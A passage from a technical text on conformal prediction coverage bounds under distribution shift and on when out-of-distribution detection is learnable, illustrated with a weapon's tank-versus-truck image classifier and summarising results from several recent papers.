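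Let $P$ be the distribution of the calibration cases and $Q$ that of the field cases, including their correct labels. The total variation distance $d$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For any fixed threshold, "the set contains the correct label" is one such event, so its probability can differ by at most $d$. Hence

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1 - \alpha - d.$$

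*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives this bound in terms of the scores. At a distance of 0.3, a 95% coverage guarantee falls to 65%.

Actual coverage can come close to the worst case given by the bound. Suppose that 30% of the vehicles in the field belong to classes absent from the training data, while the other 70% are distributed as before. The distance is then 0.3. The prediction sets for the new classes never contain the correct label, because it isn't among the labels the model can choose from, so total coverage is 0.7 × 95%, or 66.5%. A shift of the same size could also leave coverage unchanged or raise it, for example if the new cases were unusually easy versions of familiar ones.

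The subtraction matters most for strict targets. If engineers aim for 99.9% coverage, a distance of 0.01 raises the permitted miss rate elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. They may depend on each other, and each may come from a different distribution. Let $Z$ be the list of $n$ calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same list after the new case and the $i$-th calibration case have changed places. Let $R(Z)$ be the list of scores. For ordinary conformal prediction,

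$$\Pr\{Y \in C(X)\} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}\bigl(R(Z), R(Z^i)\bigr),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is total variation distance. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change the distribution, so every term in the sum is zero.

This generality weakens the guarantee. If the cases are independent and each calibration case is at distance $d$ from the new one, each term is at most $2d-d^2$. For $d=0.3$ that is 0.51, which guarantees only about 44% instead of 65%. However, because the bound compares scores rather than whole images, a change of scenery that doesn't affect the classifier's scores doesn't lower the guarantee, even if it alters most of the pixels.

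The same study extends the method by giving each calibration case a fixed weight, which is larger for cases that engineers expect to resemble the new one. Barber and colleagues tested weights that shrink by 1% for each step into the past, on the task of predicting a number from a few inputs. The coverage target was 90%. The table shows average coverage on three simulated series and on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999.

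| Data | Equal weights | More weight on recent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% |
| Electricity, shuffled order | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show the effect of exchangeability alone. Shuffling leaves the records unchanged but makes every order equally likely, and this raises coverage with equal weights from 85.2% to 89.9%.

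Giving recent cases more weight works because new labelled cases keep arriving. After an abrupt change, the loss of coverage is at most $0.99^k$, where $k$ is the number of labelled cases since the change. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and about 5 after 300. A weapon used in new conditions has no labelled cases from those conditions at first.

Coverage can fall much further. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a COVID-19 case study of several tabular prediction tasks, with target coverage near 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data from the original distribution, but from 12% to 100% on the shifted test data, so good coverage in validation was a poor guide to coverage after the shift.

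Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, tighten the theory by replacing total variation with a distance that compares only the probabilities of intervals of scores. This distance is never larger than total variation and can be much smaller. They nevertheless call the practical use of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable. The correction would vanish as calibration data accumulate only if the two distributions grew more alike, and there is no reason to expect that under a fixed shift.

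### Why one input does not reveal the distance

A weapon cannot measure $d$ from a single image, so it cannot use that image to apply the simple bound to itself. Suppose an alarm computed from one image sounds for 5% of images from the old distribution. Total variation distance is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two distributions, so at a distance of 0.3 the alarm can sound for at most 35% of images from the new one. Even the best such alarm would stay silent for at least 65% of field images, although the guarantee has already fallen to 65%.

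A single strange image doesn't establish a large distance either, since the old distribution may also have produced strange images occasionally. The distance is between two whole distributions, and one image is compatible with many pairs of them.

A large batch of images helps, but Correia and Louizos call estimating total variation impractical without access to the densities of the two distributions. The distance also depends on the correct labels, so no number of unlabelled images would reveal a change in the labels alone, as with the captured tank.

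Barber and colleagues write that no method, including their own, can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the training data. They leave open whether a system could determine from a particular dataset if coverage will probably hold.

### Reweighting requires the new frequencies

If engineers know how a shift has changed the frequency of each kind of input, they can correct for it exactly. The correction for covariate shift gives each calibration case a weight proportional to

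$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probability densities of input $x$ in the calibration data and in the field. An input that is five times as common in the field counts five times as much. The method then finds the threshold below which 95% of the total weight lies, counting the new case's own weight as if its score were infinite.

Suppose 800 of the 999 calibration images show vehicles from the side and 199 from above, and the weapon will see vehicles only from above. If the images are otherwise the same as before, the side views get zero weight and the overhead views get equal weights. The threshold is the 190th smallest of the 199 overhead scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is again at least 95%. The correction reduces the effective number of calibration images to 199, which makes the threshold less stable.

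This result holds only if the relation between image and label stays the same and every possible field input lies within the support of the calibration data. If none of the 999 images came from above, $p(x)$ would be zero for every overhead view, the ratio would be infinite and there would be nothing to reweight. Simpson's test would be close to this case if the overhead sensor produced images unlike any in training.

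A similar method handles label shift by using the ratio of class frequencies, $q(y)/p(y)$, as weights. Like the earlier correction for rarer tanks, it needs only the new class frequencies. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for any shift within the support, but it requires the ratio for every combination of image and label. They describe covariate and label shift as the main cases where engineers can realistically estimate the weights.

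Even then, the ratio is hard to estimate for images. Barber and colleagues note that for high-dimensional inputs it must be known exactly or approximated well. They add that if the data are in fact exchangeable, fixed weights keep the coverage guarantee, but weights based on an estimated ratio do not. As with the frequency of tanks, information about the ratio has to come from a batch of images or an outside source.

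### Adaptive methods require the truth after each decision

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift at all. It adjusts the target according to past results. If the sets have missed too often, the next ones become larger, and if they have missed too seldom, the next ones become smaller. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

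where $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate used to build the $t$-th set, $\alpha$ is the desired rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.95 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, which is the desired proportion.

This works for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses. The set contains every label when $\alpha_t$ is zero or below, so it can't miss, and it is empty when $\alpha_t$ is 1 or more, so it must miss. The rule therefore keeps $\alpha_t$ between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Summing the updates over $T$ decisions shows that the average miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. For $\gamma=0.01$, this bound is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and 1 point after 10,000.

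The argument requires the correct label after every decision, which is realistic for electricity forecasts because the true figure arrives half an hour later. A weapon system would need the true identity of every vehicle, including those it did not fire on. The guarantee is also an average over time, so very large prediction sets later can offset a long run of early errors. That is acceptable in forecasting, but a weapon's early errors could kill the people in the first fifty trucks.

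Large prediction sets can be too vague to act on. For example, a set containing both "tank" and "truck" does not justify firing a weapon. In the COVID-19 study, the adaptive method restored marginal coverage under severe shift, but its sets became substantially less informative.

### Robust methods require a limit on the shift

Engineers who don't know what the shift will be may still assume that it won't exceed a certain size. If they measure size by total variation distance, they can guarantee 95% coverage for every shift of up to 0.03 by aiming for 98% on the calibration data. For a limit of 0.05 or more, they would have to aim for 100%, and the sets would have to list every label. The margin has to be this large because a shift within the limit could consist entirely of cases that the sets miss.

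The robust method of Cauchois and others assumes a limit on the shift, which it measures with an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) places it in a line of work from 2018 to 2025 that prepares for the worst distribution within a chosen range. Engineers must choose that range themselves. The real shift may fall outside a range that is too small, while a range that is too large makes the prediction sets useless.

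An enemy who changes the appearance of targets makes the choice harder. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) lets engineers specify a list $\mathcal{D}$ of alterations an opponent might make to an input, such as paint patterns on a truck. For each calibration image, the method applies every alteration on the list and keeps the highest score for the correct label. It then computes the threshold from these worst-case scores. If the original cases are exchangeable and the alterations don't change the correct label, the prediction sets contain that label under all the listed alterations at once with 95% probability.

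The opponent may know how the scores work, but the main theorem assumes that the alterations don't depend on the final threshold. Engineers can partly work around this assumption by listing the best alteration for each possible threshold.

The guarantee weakens if the opponent uses an alteration that isn't on the list. Csillag and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most the average total variation distance between the actual alteration and the closest one on the list. This bound gives almost no protection when the alterations are precise. If the list contains one exact pattern of stripes and the opponent paints a slightly different one, the two never produce the same image, so the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend listing random alterations, such as stripes with a range of widths, which can overlap with what the opponent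 does.

### Methods that use unlabelled field data

Field images without labels are much easier to collect than labelled ones. Correia and Louizos use them to limit the loss of coverage through optimal transport, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A classifier assigns a score to every possible label, so even though the correct label of a field image is unknown, its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores for that image. Over a batch of images, these lowest and highest scores bound the unknown distribution of correct-label scores, which gives an upper bound on the coverage gap averaged over all coverage targets from 0 to 100%.

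The method then weights the calibration images to make the bound as small as possible. Correia and Louizos tested it on corrupted ImageNet photographs and on images from wildlife cameras, and report that it reduces the gap. It doesn't restore the original guarantee, and without prior knowledge of the shift the bounds may be loose. They are loosest when the classifier is most confident, which is also when a weapon would be most likely to fire. If a two-class classifier gives "tank" 99%, the scores are 0.01 for "tank" and 0.99 for "truck", so the bracket covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

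A narrower bracket worked well in Correia and Louizos's experiments. It replaces the extremes with the scores of labels drawn at random, either with equal probability or with the classifier's own probabilities. The second choice is meant to represent a classifier whose probabilities are correct under the new conditions. This bracket usually contained the true distribution, but Correia and Louizos can't guarantee that it will. If the classifier were confidently wrong, its probabilities would distort the distribution that is meant to reveal its errors.

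*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) goes further and calibrates on field images, using the classifier's own answers in place of correct labels. Used unchanged, these answers would hide confident mistakes, since a truck that the classifier calls a tank with 99% confidence would count as an easy, correctly labelled tank. The method therefore replaces some answers with random labels where the classifier is uncertain, which makes the threshold more cautious. The paper's lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's error on the original data and on a limit to how much the appearance of each class has changed. On three standard image datasets, the method reduced the loss of coverage under shift but produced larger prediction sets.

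A system with a batch of unlabelled data can at least test whether a shift has occurred. The COVID-19 study applied two standard tests, one of which trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new. Both tests detected a shift in every task, and neither could distinguish the tasks where coverage had barely changed from those where it had collapsed.

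## When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

A batch of field images can reveal that conditions have changed, but a weapon that encounters one vehicle at a time has to assess each image separately. Engineers could give the weapon a detector that accepts inputs like those in training and flags the rest, and have the weapon hold fire on anything flagged. But the training data contain no examples of what the detector should flag. Whether an algorithm can learn such a detector depends on what engineers can assume about the inputs they have not seen.

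### The problem in symbols

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which won an award at NeurIPS, formalised the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), by the same group, extended this work. The training data are $n$ independent labelled examples from a known distribution $D_{in}$, which covers $K$ classes. In use, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from an unknown distribution $D_{out}$, whose classes are all new. The algorithm receives no information about $D_{out}$ or $\alpha$. A perfect classifier would give each input from $D_{in}$ its correct class and each input from $D_{out}$ an extra label, $K+1$, meaning "none of these".

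For a classifier $h$, let $R_{in}(h)$ be the error rate on known inputs, counting both wrong classes and false alarms. Let $R_{out}(h)$ be the share of unknown inputs that it fails to flag. The overall risk is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in}(h) + \alpha\,R_{out}(h).$$

The algorithm selects $h$ from a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the functions that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Each pair of distributions, $D_{in}$ and $D_{out}$, is one possible world that the system might face. OOD detection is learnable for a set of worlds if some algorithm $A$ comes as close as desired to the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, given enough training data, whichever of those worlds is the real one. In symbols, there must be a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero such that, for every world in the set and every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1,

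$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n),$$

where $S$ is a training set of $n$ examples and "inf" stands for the lowest risk that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach. The output has to be nearly the best for every $\alpha$ at once, because nobody knows beforehand how many unknown inputs will turn up.

In ordinary supervised learning, where training and test data share a distribution, a suitable hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ lets one algorithm succeed for every distribution. Fang and colleagues show that no single algorithm can do this for OOD detection. They then ask for which sets of distributions a single algorithm can succeed.

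### When known and unknown inputs overlap

The algorithm's output depends only on examples from $D_{in}$, so it cannot change with $\alpha$. Its expected risk, plotted against $\alpha$, is therefore a straight line from its error rate on known inputs to its error rate on unknown ones. The lowest achievable risk can follow a bent line, because different classifiers may be best for different values of $\alpha$. A straight line can match it everywhere only if it is straight too, which gives the linear condition:

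$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h} R_{out}(h).$$

The right side of the linear condition combines the best result on known inputs with the best result on unknown inputs, even if different classifiers achieve them. The two sides are equal only if single classifiers can come arbitrarily close to both results at once. Fang and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for learnability in any set of worlds, and also sufficient when the set contains only one.

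The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose that one blurred image makes up 20% of known inputs and 50% of unknown ones, and that every other image is easy to sort. Accepting the blurred image causes no errors on known inputs but misses half of the unknown ones. Flagging it catches every unknown input but raises a false alarm on 20% of the known ones. If 10% of inputs are unknown, accepting the image gives a risk of 5% and flagging it gives 18%. If half are unknown, accepting it gives 25% and flagging it gives 10%. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, the share of unknown inputs, so a learner cannot tell from them which detector to use.

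The set of all possible worlds includes many like this one. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection is not learnable over that set unless every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ accepts and flags the same inputs. But Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this argument relies on $\alpha$ being unknown. When $\alpha$ is fixed and known, an algorithm can sometimes learn the best detector despite an overlap. In the example, that detector would still have a risk of 5% when a tenth of the inputs are unknown.

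The 2024 paper also covers AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$, and overlap between known and unknown inputs is a problem there too. Suppose that known inputs are image A or image B, equally often. In one world every unknown input is A, and in another every unknown input is B. Ranking B as more familiar than A gives an AUROC of 75% in the first world and 25% in the second, and the opposite ranking reverses these figures. The training data are the same in both worlds, so they cannot be used to determine which ranking is better.

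For a target recogniser, overlap means that a known and an unknown vehicle can produce the same image, as a tank and a turretless carrier might in fog or at long range. Many of the shifts described earlier, such as tanks becoming rarer, also involve almost complete overlap between the old and new distributions, so a detector that judges images one at a time has nothing to flag.

### VC dimension and detectors that cannot fit

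Suppose now that the distributions of known and unknown inputs have disjoint supports. A perfect detector then exists, but $\mathcal{H}$ may not contain it.

Learning theorists measure the variety in a collection of classifiers by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. A collection of detectors shatters a set of points if it contains a detector for every possible way of marking each point "accept" or "flag". The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the collection can shatter. For example, detectors that accept one interval of numbers and flag everything else have a VC dimension of 2. They can produce all four markings of two points, but no interval accepts 1 and 3 while flagging 2.

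In ordinary two-class learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fang and colleagues proved that in OOD detection it can do the reverse. Detection is not learnable over all worlds with disjoint supports if $\mathcal{H}$ has the following properties:

- Its VC dimension is finite.
- For every input, it contains some classifier that flags that input.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs its classifiers can accept.

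The intervals have all three properties. Suppose known inputs are 1 or 3, equally often, and every unknown input is 2. The interval from 1 to 3 makes no errors on known inputs, and an interval containing only 1 makes none on unknown inputs, but no interval does both. If half the inputs are unknown, the best interval has a risk of 25%, while the linear condition would require 0%. The training data contain only 1s and 3s, so they are the same whether the unknown inputs are 2s or 200s.

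Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them when inputs can take infinitely many values.

### One detector for every unknown distribution

Fang and colleagues also looked for sets of worlds in which detection is learnable. If the set contains only finitely many known distributions, and inputs are bounded, they found an exact criterion, which they call compatibility. Take any known distribution $D_{in}$ and any margin $\epsilon > 0$. The collection $\mathcal{H}$ must contain one classifier $h_\epsilon$ such that, for every unknown distribution that might accompany $D_{in}$,

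$$R_{in}(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_{h} R_{in}(h) + \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_{out}(h_\epsilon) \le \inf_{h} R_{out}(h) + \epsilon.$$

Compatibility is necessary because worlds with the same known distribution produce the same training data, so a single classifier has to work for all of them. It is sufficient, roughly, because with enough data the algorithm can identify the right known distribution from a finite list and then output the classifier that suits it. The excess risk can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

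This criterion has limited practical use. It concerns every unknown distribution that might occur, so engineers cannot check it by examining their training data. It also doesn't provide a way to find the classifier. Fang and colleagues justify the finite list by noting that researchers only ever have finitely many datasets, but each dataset is a sample that infinitely many distributions could have produced.

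Compatibility follows from simpler assumptions in one broad set of worlds. In these worlds, known and unknown inputs together cover the whole space fairly evenly, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect classifier for each world. If $\mathcal{H}$ is also limited in variety, by a measure similar to VC dimension, detection is learnable. Even coverage helps because a detector that wrongly accepts a small region can miss only a small share of the unknown inputs. An enemy who builds hundreds of decoys to one design would violate this assumption, because the decoys' images would be concentrated in a small region.

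For fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, some network size makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This result applies when the supports are disjoint but otherwise unrestricted. The same holds for detectors that put a threshold on a network's softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, or on its energy, another function of the raw scores. If a network is large enough to make detection learnable, so is any larger network that contains it.

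Digital images take finitely many values, so the theorem allows detection to be learnable for them. But a greyscale image of 45 by 45 pixels with 256 levels of brightness has about $10^{4877}$ possible values. Without further assumptions, the safe strategy is to memorise the training images and flag everything else. If a billion different images of known vehicles are equally likely, a detector trained on a million examples would still flag at least 99.9% of them. The theorem guarantees only that this rate eventually falls with more training data.

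### One sample and many possible worlds

The failure with intervals comes from a limited $\mathcal{H}$, but using a larger network does not guarantee that detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that disjoint supports are not enough for learnability even when any detector is allowed.

They also distinguished two kinds of guarantee. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for every target risk and failure probability, engineers can state a number of training examples that is enough in every world of the set, so they can plan how many images to collect. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm may keep collecting examples for as long as the particular world requires, provided that it eventually stops. Engineers then end up with an accurate detector, but they have no advance limit on how many images it will need.

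If the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs have disjoint supports, even non-uniform learning is impossible. A slightly simplified version of the proof starts with a base world in which known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every unknown input is 2. For each number $y$ between 0 and 1, there is another world in which the known inputs have a tiny gap around $y$ and every unknown input is exactly $y$.

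1. Suppose that the algorithm usually stops within a million examples in the base world. If the gap covers a billionth of the range, a million examples from the base world miss it with a probability of at least 99.9%. The training data therefore look the same in both worlds, and the algorithm produces the same detector.
2. If that detector accepts $y$ with probability $p$, its expected risk in the world with a gap at $y$ is at least about $\alpha p$. To keep the risk below some level $\lambda$, $p$ can be at most about $\lambda/\alpha$.
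3. This holds for every $y$, so the detector accepts on average at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the whole range.
4. In the base world, everything in that range is a known input. The detector wrongly flags the rest, so its expected risk there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$.

The risk in the base world also has to stay below $\lambda$. Solving $\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$ gives

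$$\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha).$$

If 10% of inputs are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below 9% in all these worlds. A program that accepts everything has a risk of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is only slightly better than having no detector. More data doesn't help, because for any number of examples, some worlds have a gap too small to detect with that many examples.

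These worlds also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable in the ordinary sense and contains, for each world separately, a classifier that is nearly the best on both known and unknown inputs. Consider detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Their VC dimension is 1, because no such detector flags two numbers in the range. For each world above, one of them makes no errors, because known inputs that are spread evenly have zero probability of landing on the excluded number. But the algorithm cannot determine from the training data which detector to use.

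For a weapon, the gap represents a kind of image missing from the training set. It may be missing because no known vehicle looks like that, or only because nobody photographed one that does.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then added assumptions about the two distributions. The table gives their results for known regions in any number of dimensions, unless otherwise noted.

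| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for known or for unknown inputs | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| Disjoint supports and a convex known region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
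| Disjoint supports, a convex known region and a density for known inputs | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the region has a limited size |

"No" means that detection fails over the full set of worlds that meet the assumption, although it may succeed over a smaller set. Where the answer is "yes", engineers must know the relevant constants beforehand, such as the distance between the supports or the size of the region. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites both lines of work and summarises the theory as allowing detection only under restrictive conditions.

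A limited size is easy to accept for images, whose pixel values are bounded. The other assumptions are harder to justify.

Smoothness here means Hölder continuity, which limits how quickly a density $f$ can change:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le C\,\lVert x-x' \rVert^{\gamma},$$

for fixed constants $C$ and $\gamma$. If the density of unknown inputs is smooth and is zero at every known input, it must be small nearby, so a detector can safely accept small regions around the training examples. For vehicles, this would mean that unknown images are never concentrated around one appearance, which the decoys built to one design would again violate. If the density of known inputs is smooth instead, known images must become gradually rarer towards the edge of the familiar region. The detector can then accept only areas with plenty of training examples. A training set that includes every radar angle up to 30°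 and none beyond it would break this assumption, since its images end abruptly.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the familiar inputs form a convex region, the natural detector accepts any input inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region containing the data. For raw images, convexity would require the average of any two familiar images to be familiar, but averaging a photo of a tank with a photo of a truck produces a double exposure that no camera would normally record.

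The detector can fail even where convexity holds. Suppose nearly all known inputs lie on the edge of a circle. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses almost all known inputs. Requiring the known inputs to have a density rules this out, because the edge of a convex region has no area. But images of a given vehicle vary mainly with a few factors, such as angle, range and lighting. They probably occupy a thin slice of the space of pixel values, as the edge of the circle does in the plane, and so have no density in that space.

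### Accepting whatever lies near a training example

The assumption closest to practical methods is that every unknown input lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every known one. The detector accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of at least one training example, and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unknown input, because anything that close to a known input must be known. Its only error is to flag a known input that lies more than $\tau$ from every training example.

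To limit that error, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the known region into $M$ cells, each small enough that any two points in it are at most $\tau$ apart. One training example in a cell is then enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. Cells that each contain less than a share $\epsilon/M$ of the known inputs can be ignored, since together they contain at most $\epsilon$. The probability that $N$ training examples all miss a particular one of the remaining cells is at most

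$$\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{M}\right)^{N} \le e^{-\epsilon N/M}.$$

There are at most $M$ such cells, so the probability of missing any of them is at most $M e^{-\epsilon N/M}$. Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability $\delta$ gives a sufficient number of examples:

$$N = \frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If the known region is ten times as wide as $\tau$ in every dimension, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one dimension, cubes of width $\tau$ can serve as cells, and $d$ dimensions require $10^d$ of them. The last column below shows how many examples guarantee, with 99.9% probability, a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

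| Dimensions | Cells | Sufficient training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9,200 |
| 2 | 100 | 115,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 30 trillion |

Garov and Chaudhuri use straight-line distance, which requires smaller cubes. For a region inside a ball of radius $R$, their limit on the number of cells is $(2\sqrt{d}\,R/\tau)^d$. With $R/\tau = 10$, this is 800 in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten dimensions.

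These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, and real data may fill only a few of the cells. But without a further assumption, a cleverer algorithm could not avoid the growth. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a "no free lunch" theorem by considering $3N$ separate locations, of which $2N$ contain known inputs and $N$ contain unknown ones. An algorithm with $N$ training examples sees at most half of the known locations. It has no way to tell the other known locations from the unknown ones, so its expected risk in some world is at least

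$$\min\left\{\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right\}.$$

In the ten-dimensional example, the region has room for 10 billion locations that are more than $\tau$ apart, so the same argument shows that 3.3 billion training examples cannot guarantee an expected risk below 25% when half the inputs are unknown. A region with no size limit has room for any number of such locations, which is why the table lists limited size as a condition for uniform learning.

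Detectors usually measure distance between a network's features rather than between raw pixels, because an image has thousands of pixels. This reduces the number of dimensions, but the gap of $\tau$ then has to exist between the features, and feature collapse can close it. Measuring distance between raw pixels brings back the earlier problem that a camera movement can produce a larger distance than a missing turret. The detector would then have to accept the turretless tank or flag familiar tanks photographed from slightly different positions.

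Fang and colleagues expect such a gap when known and unknown images differ clearly in content and style, as handwritten digits differ from colour photographs. They leave open whether detection is feasible when the two are similar. A new military truck among familiar trucks would be such a case. Garov and Chaudhuri's results show that detection can be possible without a fixed gap when the densities are smooth, but engineers would then have to justify assuming smoothness instead of a gap.

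Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties and nobody chooses the worst-case distribution for the test. These conditions are less likely to hold on a battlefield, where an enemy may look for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Garov and Chaudhuri also propose studying systems that receive a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which might allow more positive results.

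### Learning a region from examples inside it

More recent work treats the known region as a shape to learn from points inside it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study algorithms that receive only positive examples, and note that OOD detection that either accepts or flags each input is a problem of this kind. Engineers assume that the true region belongs to some family of shapes. The safest detector accepts a point only if it lies in every shape in the family that contains all the training examples. Under the engineers' assumption, the true region is one of those shapes, so the detector never accepts anything outside it.

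Ben-David and colleagues restate an older theorem that gives the exact condition for learning in this way. The regions are uniformly learnable if and only if the family has a finite VC dimension after every intersection of finitely many of its members is added to it.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes satisfy the condition, since the intersection of two such rectangles is another one (or empty). Suppose that engineers describe each image only by the sensor's angle and range, and that the known conditions are all the combinations between some minimum and maximum of each. The safest detector accepts the smallest rectangle that contains the training examples. It leaves out at most a share $\epsilon$ of known inputs if the examples reach into a strip containing $\epsilon/4$ of them along each side. In $d$ dimensions there are $2d$ sides, so

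$$N = \frac{2d}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

examples are enough. With the same 1% and 0.1% as before, this is about 3,300 examples in two dimensions and 20,000 in ten, instead of 30 trillion. The assumption about the shape of the region accounts for the whole saving. It also limits what the detector can catch: a new type of vehicle at a familiar angle and range would pass.

Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, do not satisfy the condition. Their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can shatter any number of points on a circle.

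Ben-David and colleagues' own results concern proper learning, in which the detector itself must belong to the assumed family. An engineer who has to use a fixed network design faces a similar constraint, because the network may be unable to compute the safest detector. They prove that proper learning is possible if and only if the family has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition they call uniform exterior separability. This condition requires that for every $\eta > 0$ there is a number $M(\eta)$ such that, for any training set the family can fit, one can list $M(\eta)$ shapes that each contain all the training examples, with each point outside the safest region lying in at most a fraction $\eta$ of the shapes.

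The algorithm then picks a shape from the list at random. Every shape on the list may wrongly accept some inputs, but any particular unknown input has a probability of at most $\eta$ of lying inside the chosen shape. Some families require this randomness, because no deterministic algorithm can learn them properly. Other families cannot be learned properly, even non-uniformly, although their VC dimension is only 1.

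The random choice protects against unknown inputs that do not depend on it. If an enemy captured a weapon and found out which shape its detector used, they could look for inputs that this shape wrongly accepts, and the probability $\eta$ would no longer apply.

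## Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not detecting errors

The theorems show that nobody can guarantee that an OOD detector will work unless they make assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. Engineers still build these detectors, and some do very well on standard tests. But a weapon should hold fire when its answer is wrong, and unfamiliarity is only a rough sign of error, because a classifier can correctly label images unlike any in its training data and still mislabel images that closely resemble that data.

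### Four cases

Suppose a classifier learned to tell tanks from trucks in clear weather. The table shows what a perfect OOD detector and a perfect error detector would do with four images.

| Image | Classifier's answer | OOD detector | Error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: a tank in clear weather | "Tank", right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Familiar: a truck that looks like a tank from one angle | "Tank", wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
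| Unfamiliar: a tank in snow | "Tank", right | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar: a missile launcher | "Tank", wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

With the OOD detector as its gate, the weapon would fire at the truck and hold fire on the tank in snow.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the error detector's task out-of-model-scope detection. If $y(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope of a classifier $f$ is

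$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = y(x)\},$$

and a perfect error detector rejects every input outside it. Retraining the classifier on the same data may change its scope, but doesn't change which inputs are familiar.

Errors are easier to define than unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. No particular factor marks the point where the photographs become unfamiliar, but each of the classifier's answers is usually either right or wrong.

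They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The tests covered 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, so the classifier got every one of them wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests. It did worse under covariate shift and deliberate attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

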